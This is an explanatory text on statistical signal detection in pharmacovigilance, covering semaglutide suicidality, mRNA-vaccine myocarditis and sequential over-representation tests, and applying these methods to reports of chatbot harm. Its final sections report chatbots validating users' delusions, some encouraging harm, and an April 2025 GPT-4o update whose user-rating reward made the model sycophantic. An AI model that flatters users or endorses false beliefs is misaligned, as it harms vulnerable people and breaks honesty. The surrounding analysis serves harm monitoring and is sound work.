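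Duplicates distort the ratio too. A patient, a relative, a doctor and the manufacturer may all report the same event. If 10 of model A's 30 delusion reports were duplicates, removing them would cut its PRR from 3.0 to 2.1. In *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*, Lopez, Boccia and Sessa (2026) cleaned FAERS data by keeping only the latest or most complete record for each report number. This removes repeated versions of a single report, but it misses separate reports of the same event by different people, because those have different numbers. Catching them requires matching on details such as age, date and drug, which many reports lack.

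Even with perfect reports, the ratio does not measure risk. If model A has 60 million users and the other models have 100 million, model A has 0.5 delusion reports per million users and the others have 1 per million. Model A's PRR is still 3.0 because its users seldom report anything else. A low ratio does not establish safety either. Semaglutide's ROR for completed suicide in VigiBase was 0.10, but this does not mean the drug prevents 90% of suicides.

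### Looking within subgroups

Splitting the reports by subgroup can reveal a signal that the full table conceals. In another invented example, the event is self-harm and model A is unusual only among minors:

| | Model A: self-harm / all reports | Other models: self-harm / all reports | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 90 / 1,800 (5%) | 900 / 18,000 (5%) | 1.0 |
| Minors | 12 / 100 (12%) | 30 / 1,000 (3%) | 4.0 |
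| Everyone | 102 / 1,900 (5.4%) | 930 / 19,000 (4.9%) | 1.1 |

The pooled PRR of 1.1 would not prompt a reviewer to investigate, but the PRR among minors is 4.0. The lower end of the ROR's interval for minors is about 2.2, so the signal is clear even with 12 cases.

The comparison has to stay within the subgroup, so minors who use model A should be compared with minors who use other models, because the event may be more common among minors whichever model they use. This matters for the VigiBase study's most widely noted finding, that semaglutide's ROR for suicidal thoughts was 4.45 (2.52 to 7.86) among reports that also listed an antidepressant. Schoretsanitis and colleagues treated antidepressant use as a sign of depression or anxiety, and suggested that people with these conditions may be more likely to report suicidal thoughts while taking semaglutide.

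That result comes from at most 14 reports, the number of semaglutide cases that listed an antidepressant. The gap between 4.45 and the figure for everyone else is still too large for chance to explain. The bigger problem is the comparison group, which the researchers describe as "all medications". If the comparison reports came from people in general, depression alone could push the ratio far above 1, which is confounding by indication again. A fairer test would compare semaglutide with another diabetes drug among people who also take an antidepressant.

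Without the antidepressant reports, the two measures gave different results. The ROR was 1.28 (1.03 to 1.60), which passes its threshold, while the IC was 0.36 and narrowly failed. (The paper prints the lower end of the IC's interval as −0.10, but its other figures imply about −0.01.) The researchers concluded that the signal had disappeared, but "weakened" would be more accurate, since a handful of extra reports would have made the IC pass too.

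Similarly, the results by sex are not evidence that men face a greater risk. Semaglutide passed both thresholds in men, with an ROR of 1.51, and only one in women, with an ROR of 1.35, but the intervals overlap almost completely. A split by reason for use may be more informative. *Neuropsychiatric adverse events associated with Glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists* found that semaglutide's suicide signal in US reports was stronger in people taking it for weight control than in people with diabetes. People seeking weight loss may differ in mental health, dose and exposure to news coverage, any of which could produce the difference.

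Splitting reports into subgroups leaves fewer in each. With three reports, the usual minimum, the VigiBase study's ROR for thoughts of self-injury on semaglutide was 1.11, with an interval from 0.36 to 3.46, which is compatible with anything from a large reduction in the reporting odds to more than a tripling. Missing details reduce the counts further. If only 60% of reports gave an age, as in FAERS, the 12 cases among minors in the table above would shrink to about seven.

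Splitting also multiplies the number of tests. An analyst who checks 20 events in 10 models and 8 subgroups makes 1,600 comparisons. If no model causes harm and each comparison has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, there will be about 40 false alarms. Shrinkage removes many of these, and stricter thresholds remove more, but both can delay discovery of a real harm in a small group. Analysts can also choose a few subgroups in advance for good reasons, as FDA staff did when they decided to examine adults under 25 first in the antidepressant trials.

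### What the cohort studies found

Cohort studies follow people who take a drug and people who do not, so they can measure how often a problem occurs, which spontaneous reports cannot, but their results depend on the comparison group. *Association of semaglutide with risk of suicidal ideation in a real-world cohort*, by Wang, Volkow and colleagues (2024), used US health records on 240,618 people with overweight or obesity. Over six months, first-time suicidal thoughts were recorded at about a quarter of the rate in people on semaglutide as in people on other weight-loss drugs (a hazard ratio of 0.27, where 1 would mean equal rates). Among people with earlier suicidal thoughts, the hazard ratio for a recurrence was 0.44. Differences this large probably don't come from the benefits of semaglutide alone. Some other weight-loss drugs carry suicidality warnings themselves, and doctors may prescribe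 them to different patients.

Two Scandinavian studies compared GLP-1 drugs with other diabetes drugs because doctors prescribe them at a similar stage of the illness. Ueda and colleagues followed 298,553 people in Sweden and Denmark who started either a GLP-1 drug or an SGLT2 inhibitor, such as dapagliflozin. Stanislaus, Winther-Jensen and colleagues (2026), in *GLP-1 receptor agonists and risk of suicide or suicide attempts*, used Danish records and added a comparison with DPP-4 inhibitors. Both teams separately examined people with a psychiatric history, the subgroup in which harm would be most likely.

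| Study and comparison drug | Outcome | Hazard ratio, everyone | Hazard ratio, psychiatric history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ueda and colleagues, SGLT2 inhibitors | Death by suicide | 1.25 (0.83–1.88) | 1.25 (0.77–2.02) |
| Stanislaus and colleagues, SGLT2 inhibitors | Suicide or attempt within a year | 0.93 (0.57–1.52) | 0.97 (0.55–1.71) |
| Stanislaus and colleagues, DPP-4 inhibitors | Suicide or attempt within a year | 0.58 (0.37–0.91) | 0.52 (0.31–0.86) |

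None of these figures shows an increased risk or suggests that the drugs are more dangerous for people with a psychiatric history. But the intervals are wide. The first study recorded 77 suicides on GLP-1 drugs and 71 on SGLT2 inhibitors. Its result for people with a psychiatric history is compatible with up to one extra death a year for every 2,900 treated. For suicide combined with non-fatal self-harm, which is more common, the hazard ratio for everyone was 0.83 (0.70 to 0.97).

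Stanislaus and colleagues also compared the same patients before and after they started a GLP-1 drug and found fewer suicides and attempts afterward. The number also fell after patients started either of the other two drug classes, so the fall probably had little to do with GLP-1 drugs in particular.

A larger study of people with depression or anxiety points towards benefit. HCPLive describes a Swedish analysis of 95,490 such people who took diabetes medicines, which compared each person's periods on a GLP-1 drug with their periods off it. The hazard ratio for worsening mental illness on semaglutide was 0.58 (0.51 to 0.65). Worsening depression was 44% less common, according to Griffith University's *Diabetes and obesity medication may lower the risk of worsening mental health* (2026). Comparing people with themselves controls for stable differences between people, such as genes and childhood,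 but not for changes over time. For example, someone whose mental health is deteriorating may stop collecting prescriptions, which would make the drug look protective.

*Impact of Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists on Mental Health*, a systematic review, found no increased risk in nine of ten cohort studies. The tenth, in people with obesity, reported roughly twice the suicidal behaviour and three times the depression among those taking a GLP-1 drug as among those taking none. This comparison is more vulnerable to differences between people who seek treatment and people who don't than the one in the Scandinavian studies, where everyone was starting treatment.

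### The regulators' decisions

The EMA's safety committee asked manufacturers for more data in November 2023. According to EMA's *Meeting highlights from the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) 8-11 April 2024* (2024), the committee considered laboratory research, trials, post-approval reports, the study by Wang and colleagues, and its own study of people with type 2 diabetes. In April 2024 it concluded that the evidence did not support a causal link, and it left the product information unchanged. The VigiBase study, published four months later, argued for a precaution covering people with psychiatric disorders.

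The FDA's preliminary review, published in January 2024, found no association in trials, but each trial had so few cases that the estimate was very uncertain. The results could also depend on how trials counted cases. In pooled liraglutide trials, 9 of 3,384 people on the drug and 2 of 1,941 on placebo had adverse event reports of suicidality, but a questionnaire designed to detect suicidality found suicidal thoughts in 1.0% of each group.

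The agency therefore pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients. It found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behaviour, or in anxiety, depression, irritability or psychosis. It also used insurance claims from people with type 2 diabetes to compare intentional self-harm in 1.16 million starting a GLP-1 drug and 1.08 million starting an SGLT2 inhibitor, and again found no increase. On January 13, 2026, FDA asked manufacturers to remove the warning from Saxenda, Wegovy and Zepbound, which is Eli Lilly's weight-loss version of a related drug, tirzepatide. Diabetes versions of GLP-1 drugs had never carried the warning.

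The decision was reasonable, since the warning had come from other medicines and large studies of GLP-1 drugs did not support it. The evidence is weaker for people with mental illness, the subgroup that prompted most concern. The main obesity trials of semaglutide excluded people with recent major depression, severe psychiatric disorders or past suicide attempts, and the FDA's announcement gives no separate result for people with mental illness. Insurance claims record self-harm that needed medical care, whereas the original Icelandic reports concerned suicidal thoughts. Ueda reviewed the evidence in October 2026 and found no support for an increased risk in patients as a whole, but noted that suicidal thoughts are poorly recorded and that data on people at high psychiatric risk remain limited.

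### What an AI version would need

Disproportionality analysis would be easy to run on reports about chatbots, but only if a shared coding scheme made the reports comparable. Drug regulators use a common dictionary of medical terms called MedDRA, and Lopez and colleagues counted 9,168 distinct terms in one FAERS sample. If one AI developer files a case under "delusion" and another files a similar one under "unusual beliefs", the PRR will reflect their filing habits. The scheme would also need terms that medicine lacks, such as one for a chatbot endorsing a user's false belief. Analysts would need a way to group related terms, such as suicidal thoughts, suicidal depression and thoughts of self-injury, which VigiBase records separately.

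The database would also have to cover several developers. A company with only its own reports can compare its models with each other, but it cannot tell whether 15% is a high share for delusions. Even a shared database would not reveal a harm that every chatbot causes equally, because the PRR would be close to 1. Detecting such a harm would require comparing chatbots with other products, such as search engines, or running a test that uses a known reference population.

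Each report should also record the model version and the date. Suppose 15 of model A's 30 delusion reports involve one short-lived version that accounts for only 25 of the model's 200 reports. That version's PRR against other models is 12, while the PRR for the rest of model A is 1.7. A database that stored only the product's name would give only the original PRR of 3.0, and an investigator could spend months examining the wrong version. Users often don't know which version they have, so developers would need to attach it to the report automatically.

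## Heart inflammation in young men after COVID-19 vaccination and a test that finds the affected group

Disproportionality analysis compares products, so it needs reports about many of them. Anyone with reports about only one product can instead compare groups of its users, if they know each group's size. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, designed a test that makes this comparison as reports arrive. They tried it on myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle that the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna COVID-19 vaccines caused in a small number of people, most of them young men.

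### How the harm came to light

Both vaccines use messenger RNA (mRNA), and neither of the original trials reported any myocarditis, according to *Clinical Presentation and Outcomes of Myocarditis Post mRNA Vaccination*. Israel's health ministry began actively looking for cases in February 2021 after early reports from doctors (*The benefit of vaccination against COVID-19 outweighs the potential risk of myocarditis*). Case series were published that spring. One, summarised in *Myocardial infarction or myocarditis*, described six men with a median age of 23, five of whom fell ill after their second dose. By the end of May, Israel had found 136 definite or probable cases after the second dose among about 5.1 million people. Of the 136 cases, 91% were male and 76% were under 30 (*Rare Heterogeneous Adverse Events Associated with mRNA-Based COVID-19 Vaccines*).

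In the United States, reports of heart inflammation went to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the FDA runs with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anyone can file a report, and clinicians had to report serious events after COVID-19 vaccination. A group of vaccine safety experts reviewed the data every week. CDC's *COVID-19 VaST Work Group Report* (2021) for May 17 noted that the cases were mostly in young people, more often male, and usually began within four days of vaccination, but that the rates "have not differed from expected baseline rates". The May 24 edition reported more VAERS cases than expected among people aged 16 to 24 after the second dose.

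Oster, Shay and colleagues (2022), in *Myocarditis Cases Reported After mRNA-Based COVID-19 Vaccination in the US*, later reviewed the 1,991 reports that VAERS had received by the end of August and confirmed 1,626 as probable or definite myocarditis. Their rates for the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine show how narrow the affected group was:

| Group | Reported cases per million second doses, within 7 days | Expected cases in 7 days without a vaccine |
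|---|---|---|
| Males 12–15 | 70.7 | 0.5 |
| Males 16–17 | 105.9 | 1.3 |
| Men 18–24 | 52.4 | 1.8 |
| Men 25–29 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Men 30–39 | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Men 50–64 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Women 18–24 | 4.1 | 0.4 |

Across all 354 million doses of both vaccines, the rate was only about 3.8 per million. Oster and colleagues think this low rate explains the delay, because many cases appeared only once younger people could get vaccinated.

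Researchers using a second US system missed the signal for a related reason. The Vaccine Safety Datalink uses health records from eight US health plans, so it does not depend on anyone filing a report. *Surveillance for Adverse Events After COVID-19 mRNA Vaccination* (2021) describes weekly checks that compared 6.2 million vaccinated people in the first three weeks after a dose with similar people in weeks four to six after a dose. No outcome met the threshold for a signal, because the main analysis pooled all ages and the average vaccinated person was 49. ContagionLive reported that when the researchers looked only at people aged 12 to 39 in the first week after a dose, they estimated 6.3 extra cases of heart inflammation per million doses.

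On June 23, a CDC advisory committee decided that the benefits of vaccination still outweighed the risk in every group. Gargano, Wallace and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Use of mRNA COVID-19 Vaccine After Reports of Myocarditis Among Vaccine Recipients* that, over 120 days, a million second doses in males aged 12 to 29 would prevent about 560 hospital admissions and six deaths from COVID-19, and cause 39 to 47 cases of myocarditis. The margin was smaller for boys aged 12 to 17, with 215 admissions and two deaths prevented and 56 to 69 cases of myocarditis caused. The FDA added information about myocarditis to the vaccines' fact sheets, and the committee kept recommending vaccination from age 12.

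### The over-representation test

Dai and colleagues compare each group's share of the reports with its share of a reference population. If men aged 18 to 29 make up 8% of vaccinated people but 30% of those with reported myocarditis, the difference needs explaining. The test checks whether the first share is more than β times the second, where the analyst chooses β in advance. With β = 2, the test flags a group that makes up 8% of users only if it accounts for more than 16% of reports, by a margin that chance would rarely produce.

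A group can be over-represented because it suffers more harm or because it is quicker to complain. Dai and colleagues deal with this by making an explicit assumption about reporting. Let ρ be the ratio of reports to harms among all users, and let ρ_G be the same ratio within group G. The assumption is that ρ_G is at most b times ρ. The group's relative risk (RR), meaning its rate of harm divided by the average rate for all users, is then at least β/b. The proof takes three steps:

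1. By Bayes' rule, P(report | G)/P(report) = P(G | report)/P(G). The right-hand side is the group's share of reports divided by its share of users, which is at least β.
2. Since P(report | G) = ρ_G × P(harm | G) and P(report) = ρ × P(harm), the left-hand side also equals (ρ_G/ρ) × RR.
3. As ρ_G/ρ is at most b, it follows that β ≤ b × RR, and so RR ≥ β/b.

Suppose that no group's ratio of reports to harms exceeds the average by more than 25%, so b = 1.25. If a group's share of reports is at least 1.75 times its share of users, its relative risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4, which means its members suffer the harm at least 40% more often than the average user.

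If every group reported one harm in eight, each group's share of the reports would be the same as with complete reporting, and the test would only take longer. Under-reporting is a problem when it differs between groups, and those differences can't be detected from the reports alone. Vaccine data give some idea of their size. *COVID-19 vaccine boosters for young adults* cites CDC estimates of myocarditis after a booster in males aged 16 to 17, which were 1 in 41,500 from VAERS and about 1 in 5,000 from health records, an eightfold gap. For men aged 18 to 29, the gap was somewhere between fivefold and fifteenfold, depending on the vaccine and exact ages. Assuming b = 1.25 is therefore optimistic, even in a system where doctors have a duty to report.

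### Checking after every report

Reports arrive one at a time, and analysts don't want to wait a year to analyse them. But if they run an ordinary significance test after each report, every test is another chance of a false alarm, and they will almost certainly get one eventually. The researchers using the Vaccine Safety Datalink therefore required stronger evidence at each weekly check, a P value below 0.0048, which kept the overall chance of a false alarm for each outcome below 5% over two years. Dai and colleagues use tests that don't require a schedule of checks.

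The first is a sequential Z-test, which counts reports:

1. Start a count at zero for every group.
2. When a report arrives, add one to the count of each group the person belongs to. Groups can overlap.
3. After t reports, calculate each group's threshold, which is tβμ + C√(2.07 t ln(N(2 + log₂t)²/α)). Here μ is the group's share of users, N is the number of groups and α is the acceptable chance of ever flagging any group wrongly.
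4. Flag every group whose count exceeds its threshold.

The first term is the largest number of reports expected from a group that is over-represented by a factor of at most β. The second is an allowance for chance, which grows more slowly than the number of reports. Suppose minors make up 5% of a chatbot's users, β is 2, there are 29 groups and α is 0.1. With C = ½, the test flags minors if they account for 33 of the first 100 reports, or 175 of the first 1,000. The required share falls from 33% to 17.5% and approaches 10% as reports accumulate.

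Setting C to ½ makes the guarantee hold for any number of reports. A smaller value, √(βμ(1 − βμ)), makes the test faster, but the guarantee is then only approximate and is least reliable early on. Dai and colleagues therefore kept that version from flagging anything in the vaccine data before the 25th report.

The second method treats the test as a series of bets against the idea that the group is not over-represented:

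1. Give each group an imaginary stake of 1.
2. Before each report, choose a bet λ between 0 and 1, using only earlier reports.
3. If the next report comes from the group, multiply the stake by 1 + λ(1 − βμ). Otherwise, multiply it by 1 − λβμ.
4. Adjust λ. It starts at zero, rises after reports from the group and falls after other reports, in steps that get smaller as evidence accumulates.
5. Flag the group if its stake reaches N/α.

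For the minors above, βμ is 0.10. With λ fixed at 0.5 for simplicity, a report from a minor multiplies the stake by 1.45 and any other report multiplies it by 0.95. If exactly 10% of reports come from minors, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.45 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 1, so the bet is fair and the stake does not grow on average. If 30% come from minors, the stake typically grows by about 8% per report and reaches the threshold of 29/0.1 = 290 after about 75 reports.

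This also explains why the analyst may check the results as often as they like. A gambler who starts with 1 unit in a fair or losing game has at most a 1 in 290 chance of ever reaching 290. If the chance were higher, the gambler could stop on reaching 290 and come out ahead on average, which such a game doesn't allow. This limit, called Ville's inequality, covers the whole sequence of reports, so it still holds if the analyst checks after every one.

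The threshold of 290 also corrects for testing many groups. A single group would need a stake of only 10 to limit the chance of error to 10%. With 29 groups, each is allowed a 1 in 290 chance of error, so the total chance is at most 10%. This is the Bonferroni correction, and it adds little delay here because the stake grows exponentially. In the example, testing 290 groups instead of 29 would require only about 30 more reports.

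### The replay on vaccine reports

Dai and colleagues ran the tests on VAERS reports that mentioned myocarditis after a COVID-19 vaccine, in the order the reports arrived. They divided people by age and sex into 29 groups and set α to 0.1. They chose β = 2, assuming that no group files false reports at more than twice the average rate of all reports. They then repeated the tests with higher values of β, which the method allows.

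| β | Test | Men 18–29 flagged | Males 12–17 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Betting-style | 61 reports (March 23) | 241 reports (May 8) |
| 2 | Z-test, C = ½ | 69 reports (March 28) | 530 reports (May 30) |
| 2 | Z-test, faster version | 34 reports (February 22) | 256 reports (May 10) |
| 3 | Betting-style | 80 reports (April 5) | 302 reports (May 15) |
| 3 | Z-test, C = ½ | 111 reports (April 20) | 612 reports (June 6) |
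| 3 | Z-test, faster version | 70 reports (March 30) | 324 reports (May 18) |

At β = 2, the betting-style test flagged men aged 18 to 29 about eight weeks before the CDC's experts described the pattern on May 17. It flagged males aged 12 to 17 two days before the FDA authorised a vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds, so the early cases in that group were presumably almost all aged 16 or 17.

The comparison makes the test look better than it should, because the researchers already knew that the harm was myocarditis and that it affected young men. They suggest that the early case studies could have directed an analyst to the condition. That is plausible, since the CDC and FDA had put myocarditis on their list of events to watch when vaccination began. But an analyst in March would have had to check the other events on the list too. The Vaccine Safety Datalink team monitored 23 outcomes, and testing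 23 outcomes in 29 groups would raise the betting threshold from 290 to 6,670, which is about 55% more evidence on a logarithmic scale. At the rate reports were arriving, the test would probably have flagged the harm around mid-April, still a month before the experts' meeting.

The group sizes were also partly estimates. The CDC published vaccination coverage by age and by sex but not by both together, so Dai and colleagues multiplied the two shares. If 6% of vaccinated people were aged 12 to 17 and 48% were male, they would assume that 2.9% were males aged 12 to 17. At β = 2, this would matter only if uptake differed greatly between the sexes within an age group. Timing is a larger concern, because the basic test treats each group's share as fixed, while the vaccinated population became younger month by month. A share calculated late in the campaign would be too high for young men in March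 and would delay the flag.

A more basic limitation is that the flag does not show that the vaccine caused the cases. The test compares vaccinated people with other vaccinated people and counts every case after vaccination, including coincidental ones. Even without vaccination, the expected weekly rate of myocarditis is 1.5 to 1.8 per million for men aged 18 to 29, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 for men aged 30 to 64. Young men would therefore be over-represented in the reports even if the vaccine were harmless, perhaps twofold, which is about what β = 2 is meant to detect. The flags at β = 3 are more persuasive, but the main evidence of causation was that men aged 18 to 24 had 30 times as many cases as expected in the week after a second dose.

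The betting-style test needs far more reports to find milder disparities. In a second experiment, Dai and colleagues used real loan records to simulate complaints from people refused mortgages by three large US lenders. They looked among 115 groups for those in which lenders refused unusually many applicants with healthy finances. When these applicants were the most likely to complain, the test needed an average of 638 reports to flag a group at β = 1.2 and about 16,400 at β = 1.8. When the applicants with the weakest finances complained most, it needed only about 4,600 reports at β = 1.8, but the groups it flagged were less severely affected, with an average relative risk of 1.76 instead of 1.98. Poor reporting therefore produced faster but less informative flags, though the flagged groups still had a genuine excess.

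### How well the test would suit chatbots

The test needs each group's share of users, which a chatbot developer would usually have to estimate. An error in that estimate matters as much as a wrong assumption about reporting. If a group is k times as large as estimated, the guaranteed relative risk falls from β/b to β/(kb). For example, if a developer believes that 5% of its users are minors but the true figure is 7%, k is 1.4 and the earlier guaranteed relative risk of 1.4 falls to 1.0, which is no evidence of extra harm. Teenagers who claim to be adults could cause this error, unless they also give a false age when they report.

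The test can also be used on groups that are not demographic. Dai and colleagues mention testing whether one batch of a medicine produces more reports than its share of patients would suggest. A chatbot developer could do the same with model versions, whose shares of use it knows exactly. The developer could also test heavy users, but would have to decide whether to measure their share by accounts or by hours. People who use a chatbot for ten times as long have more opportunities for something to go wrong, so they will almost always look over-represented in the reports if their share is measured by accounts.

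In the worked example at the start of this reference, vulnerable people were 1% of users, and after the harmful update they would file about 24 of some 70 reports a month. With β = 2 and 29 groups, a well-chosen bet would typically flag them after about 26 reports, or within two weeks. The test's main weakness is that it would also have flagged them before the update, after about 58 reports, when they filed 12 of about 70 a month. It correctly shows that vulnerable users come to more harm, which the developer could have guessed, but it doesn't show that the update made things worse. To show that, the analyst would have to compare the group's share of reports before and after the update. Dai and colleagues say that the same algorithms could use other baselines, but that linking the result to actual rates of harm would take new analysis.

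The test also cannot find a group that rarely reports harm. Suppose a group suffers harm at five times the average rate but reports each harm only a fifth as often. Its share of reports then equals its share of users, so the test will not flag it. This could realistically happen with chatbots, because a person who has come to believe a delusion does not think the chatbot has harmed them, and a teenager may hide the conversations. Relatives can report on their behalf, but isolated users are the least likely to have relatives who notice. The absence of a flag is therefore not evidence that a group is safe. The test cannot detect a harm that affects every group equally either, because each group's share of reports stays the same.

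Small groups take longest to find, even when the harm is equally disproportionate. The table assumes that each group's share of reports is four times its share of users, with β = 2, 29 groups, α = 0.1 and the best constant bet:

| Group's share of users | Share of reports | Typical number of reports before a flag | Of which from the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 56 | 22 |
| 1% | 4% | 715 | 29 |
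| 0.1% | 0.4% | 7,300 | 29 |

In each case, the test needs 20 to 30 reports from the group itself, and a small group takes longer to supply them. The delay may be tolerable for a large chatbot, because 0.1% of several hundred million users is several hundred thousand people, but it would be a serious obstacle for a small companion app.

### Aggregated individual reporting

Three of the four researchers behind the test also wrote the 2026 proposal for a public system of reports about AI. Dai and colleagues call the system aggregated individual reporting. People affected by a particular AI system report specific experiences with it, and someone combines the reports over time to work out how the system behaves. Certain results then trigger action, such as withdrawing a model version. The over-representation test is one way to combine the reports, and grouping written complaints by topic is another.

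Dai and colleagues think existing databases of AI incidents do not qualify because they mostly collect news stories about many different systems. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's complaint database comes closer, but the Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond only to that complaint. Outside researchers have found worrying patterns in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted. VAERS staff look for patterns across reports, which is why the system could help identify the group at risk of myocarditis.

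It is hard to decide who should run such a system. A developer knows when it changed its model and can reverse the change, but can also ignore the findings or keep them private. A hospital that uses an AI product can change its own rules and pressure the supplier. A government agency or charity can apply legal or public pressure, but sees little beyond the reports. If developers published a breakdown of users by age, region and hours of use, outsiders could run the over-representation test without seeing conversations.

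Dai and colleagues take seriously the objection that reports may be too biased to use, or that people may try to game the system, as they do when they flood a product with hostile reviews. The test offers little protection against coordinated false reports, since about 30 would probably be enough to flag a small group. That is tolerable if a flag leads someone to read the reports and investigate, but not if it automatically triggers a restriction. VAERS also accepts unverified reports and relies on investigation to check them. Oster and colleagues checked the 1,991 myocarditis reports and found that 208 did not meet the definition and 157 lacked enough information to tell. Checking a chatbot report would be harder, because there is no equivalent of a blood test for heart damage, though a transcript would help.

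Another objection is that too few people will report harms, as happens with drugs. A button inside the chatbot would make reporting easier, but the people who press it may differ from those who would fill in a long form, which would change b. Dai and colleagues say that only a working system can show how people would behave.

Developers may also have no reason to act on the results. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, collected reports from volunteers about YouTube's recommendations and found that the algorithm was disproportionately responsible for videos people regretted watching. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed anything. Many such outside projects also depend on foundation grants and close when the grants end. FairFare, a similar project on ride-hailing drivers' pay, did lead to legislation, but its question was narrow and the drivers already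 knew they had a grievance, whereas many people harmed by a chatbot may not know it.

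## Reports of delusions and deaths linked to chatbots

No regulator runs a scheme designed to collect reports of harm from general-purpose chatbots. The nearest equivalents are a web form run by a support group, the Human Line Project, and databases that researchers and volunteers build from news stories. These sources contain signals worth investigating, but they cannot show how common the harm is, and even the counts of known cases differ between databases.

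### The Human Line Project's 185 accounts

The Human Line Project is a Canadian group for people who believe that a chatbot damaged their own mental health or that of someone close to them. Between August 7, 2025 and February 2, 2026, it received 237 responses to its form, 137 from people writing about themselves and 100 about someone else. The group removed names and contact details and passed the responses to researchers at King's College London. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed them in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*. After discarding duplicates and responses with too little detail, they had 95 first-hand and 90 second-hand accounts. Most second-hand accounts came from close relatives (40) or partners (27).

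Two raters with clinical experience read each account and coded each feature as present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned or explicitly absent. A third rater settled disagreements. The raters could not examine anyone or check medical records, and they often disagreed about whether an account described a delusion. Their initial codes matched 71% of the time, for a kappa of 0.52, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

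The final coding found delusions in 102 of the 185 accounts (55%). Of these, 58 involved grandiose beliefs, 35 persecutory beliefs, and 47 a belief that the AI was conscious. In 50 of the 102, the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Only three of the 185 accounts mentioned a chatbot challenging a belief. These figures do not measure how chatbots usually respond to delusions, because a short account may leave out what the chatbot wrote. Also, people who were talked out of a delusion by a chatbot have little reason to contact a support group.

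The accounts included 39 hospital admissions and 31 lost jobs, and four of the second-hand accounts described a death by suicide. No one can calculate a suicide rate from these four deaths. ChatGPT alone has about 900 million weekly users. At roughly the world average of 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year, about 81,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect.

Morrin and colleagues report a previous psychiatric diagnosis in 32.4% of accounts. The true figure is almost certainly higher, because the form for second-hand accounts had no question about diagnoses. Among people writing about themselves, 54.7% reported a previous diagnosis and 31% had used the chatbot for emotional support or mental health. Confounding by indication is therefore a serious problem, because some people may have turned to the chatbot when they were already unwell.

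The two kinds of account also describe rather different problems:

| Feature coded as present | First-hand accounts | Second-hand accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 31% | 84% |
| Loss of insight | 22% | 60% |
| Relationship breakdown | 19% | 48% |
| First episode of a mental illness | 32% | 59% |
| Belief that the AI was conscious | 17% | 46% |
| Chatbot validated beliefs | 38% | 26% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21% | 1% |

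People who have lost insight into their illness are unlikely to report this, and relatives may mainly report the most severe cases. The wording of the form probably matters too, since it asked relatives directly about isolation and belief in a conscious AI. The last two rows show the opposite pattern, perhaps because relatives seldom read the conversations. Relatives' accounts may therefore be better evidence about the illness, while users' own accounts may be better evidence about the chatbot.

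One of the researchers runs the Human Line Project, and two others have OpenAI funding for unrelated work. The clinicians at King's coded the accounts independently of the group.

### The update of April 2025

Only 86 of the accounts said when the harm began, and most of those dates fell in the second and third quarters of 2025. Morrin and colleagues point to two possibly relevant changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT in April 2025. It extended the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations and released the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

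OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of the April update. During training, the model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The update combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

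Before release, the update did well in most of OpenAI's tests, and the small number of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong. It began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

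The trial with users could not have revealed harm to a vulnerable subgroup, because OpenAI measured ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. A person whose delusion the chatbot confirmed would probably rate it highly and use it more, which OpenAI would have read as success. A larger trial with the same measures would only have made OpenAI more confident in that reading. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good.

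### Why onsets cluster in mid-2025

The update cannot explain the whole cluster, because it was live for only about five of the 183 days in those two quarters. If the 86 onsets were spread evenly, only two or three would have occurred while it was live. The update may have started some illnesses that became obvious later, but that should produce a peak in the spring, not a cluster lasting until September. Milder, longer-lasting sycophancy fits the dates better. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o before the update, and kept the model as ChatGPT's default until August.

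The timing of the memory feature also fits better. Paying users got it on April 10, and free users started to get it on June 3 (Willison, 2025). OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024, updated June 2025) describes the free version as more limited. Memory could plausibly make delusions worse, because a false belief from one conversation can carry over into the next. OpenAI found that memory sometimes worsened sycophancy, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The feature stayed in place after September, so it does not explain why fewer onsets date from the end of the year.

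Growing use does not fully explain the timing of the onsets either. ChatGPT had about 300 million weekly users in January 2025 and about 850 million in December. If the risk per user had stayed constant, the last quarter should have had the most onsets.

The dates of the survey may explain the missing cases. Symptoms had lasted a median of four months in the accounts that gave a duration, so someone writing in August might describe an illness that began in April. Someone who fell ill in December had only a few weeks to recognise the problem and find the form before collection ended. Growing use combined with this delay would produce a cluster in mid-2025 even if ChatGPT had not changed.

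Publicity probably increased the number of recent cases reported. In June 2025 the New York Times published a widely read article about users who had "spiraled" after talking to ChatGPT, which prompted Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI*. After such coverage, people who had recently become ill would be especially likely to connect their illness to a chatbot and report it. The reporting form opened two months after the article, so publicity could have affected any of the accounts.

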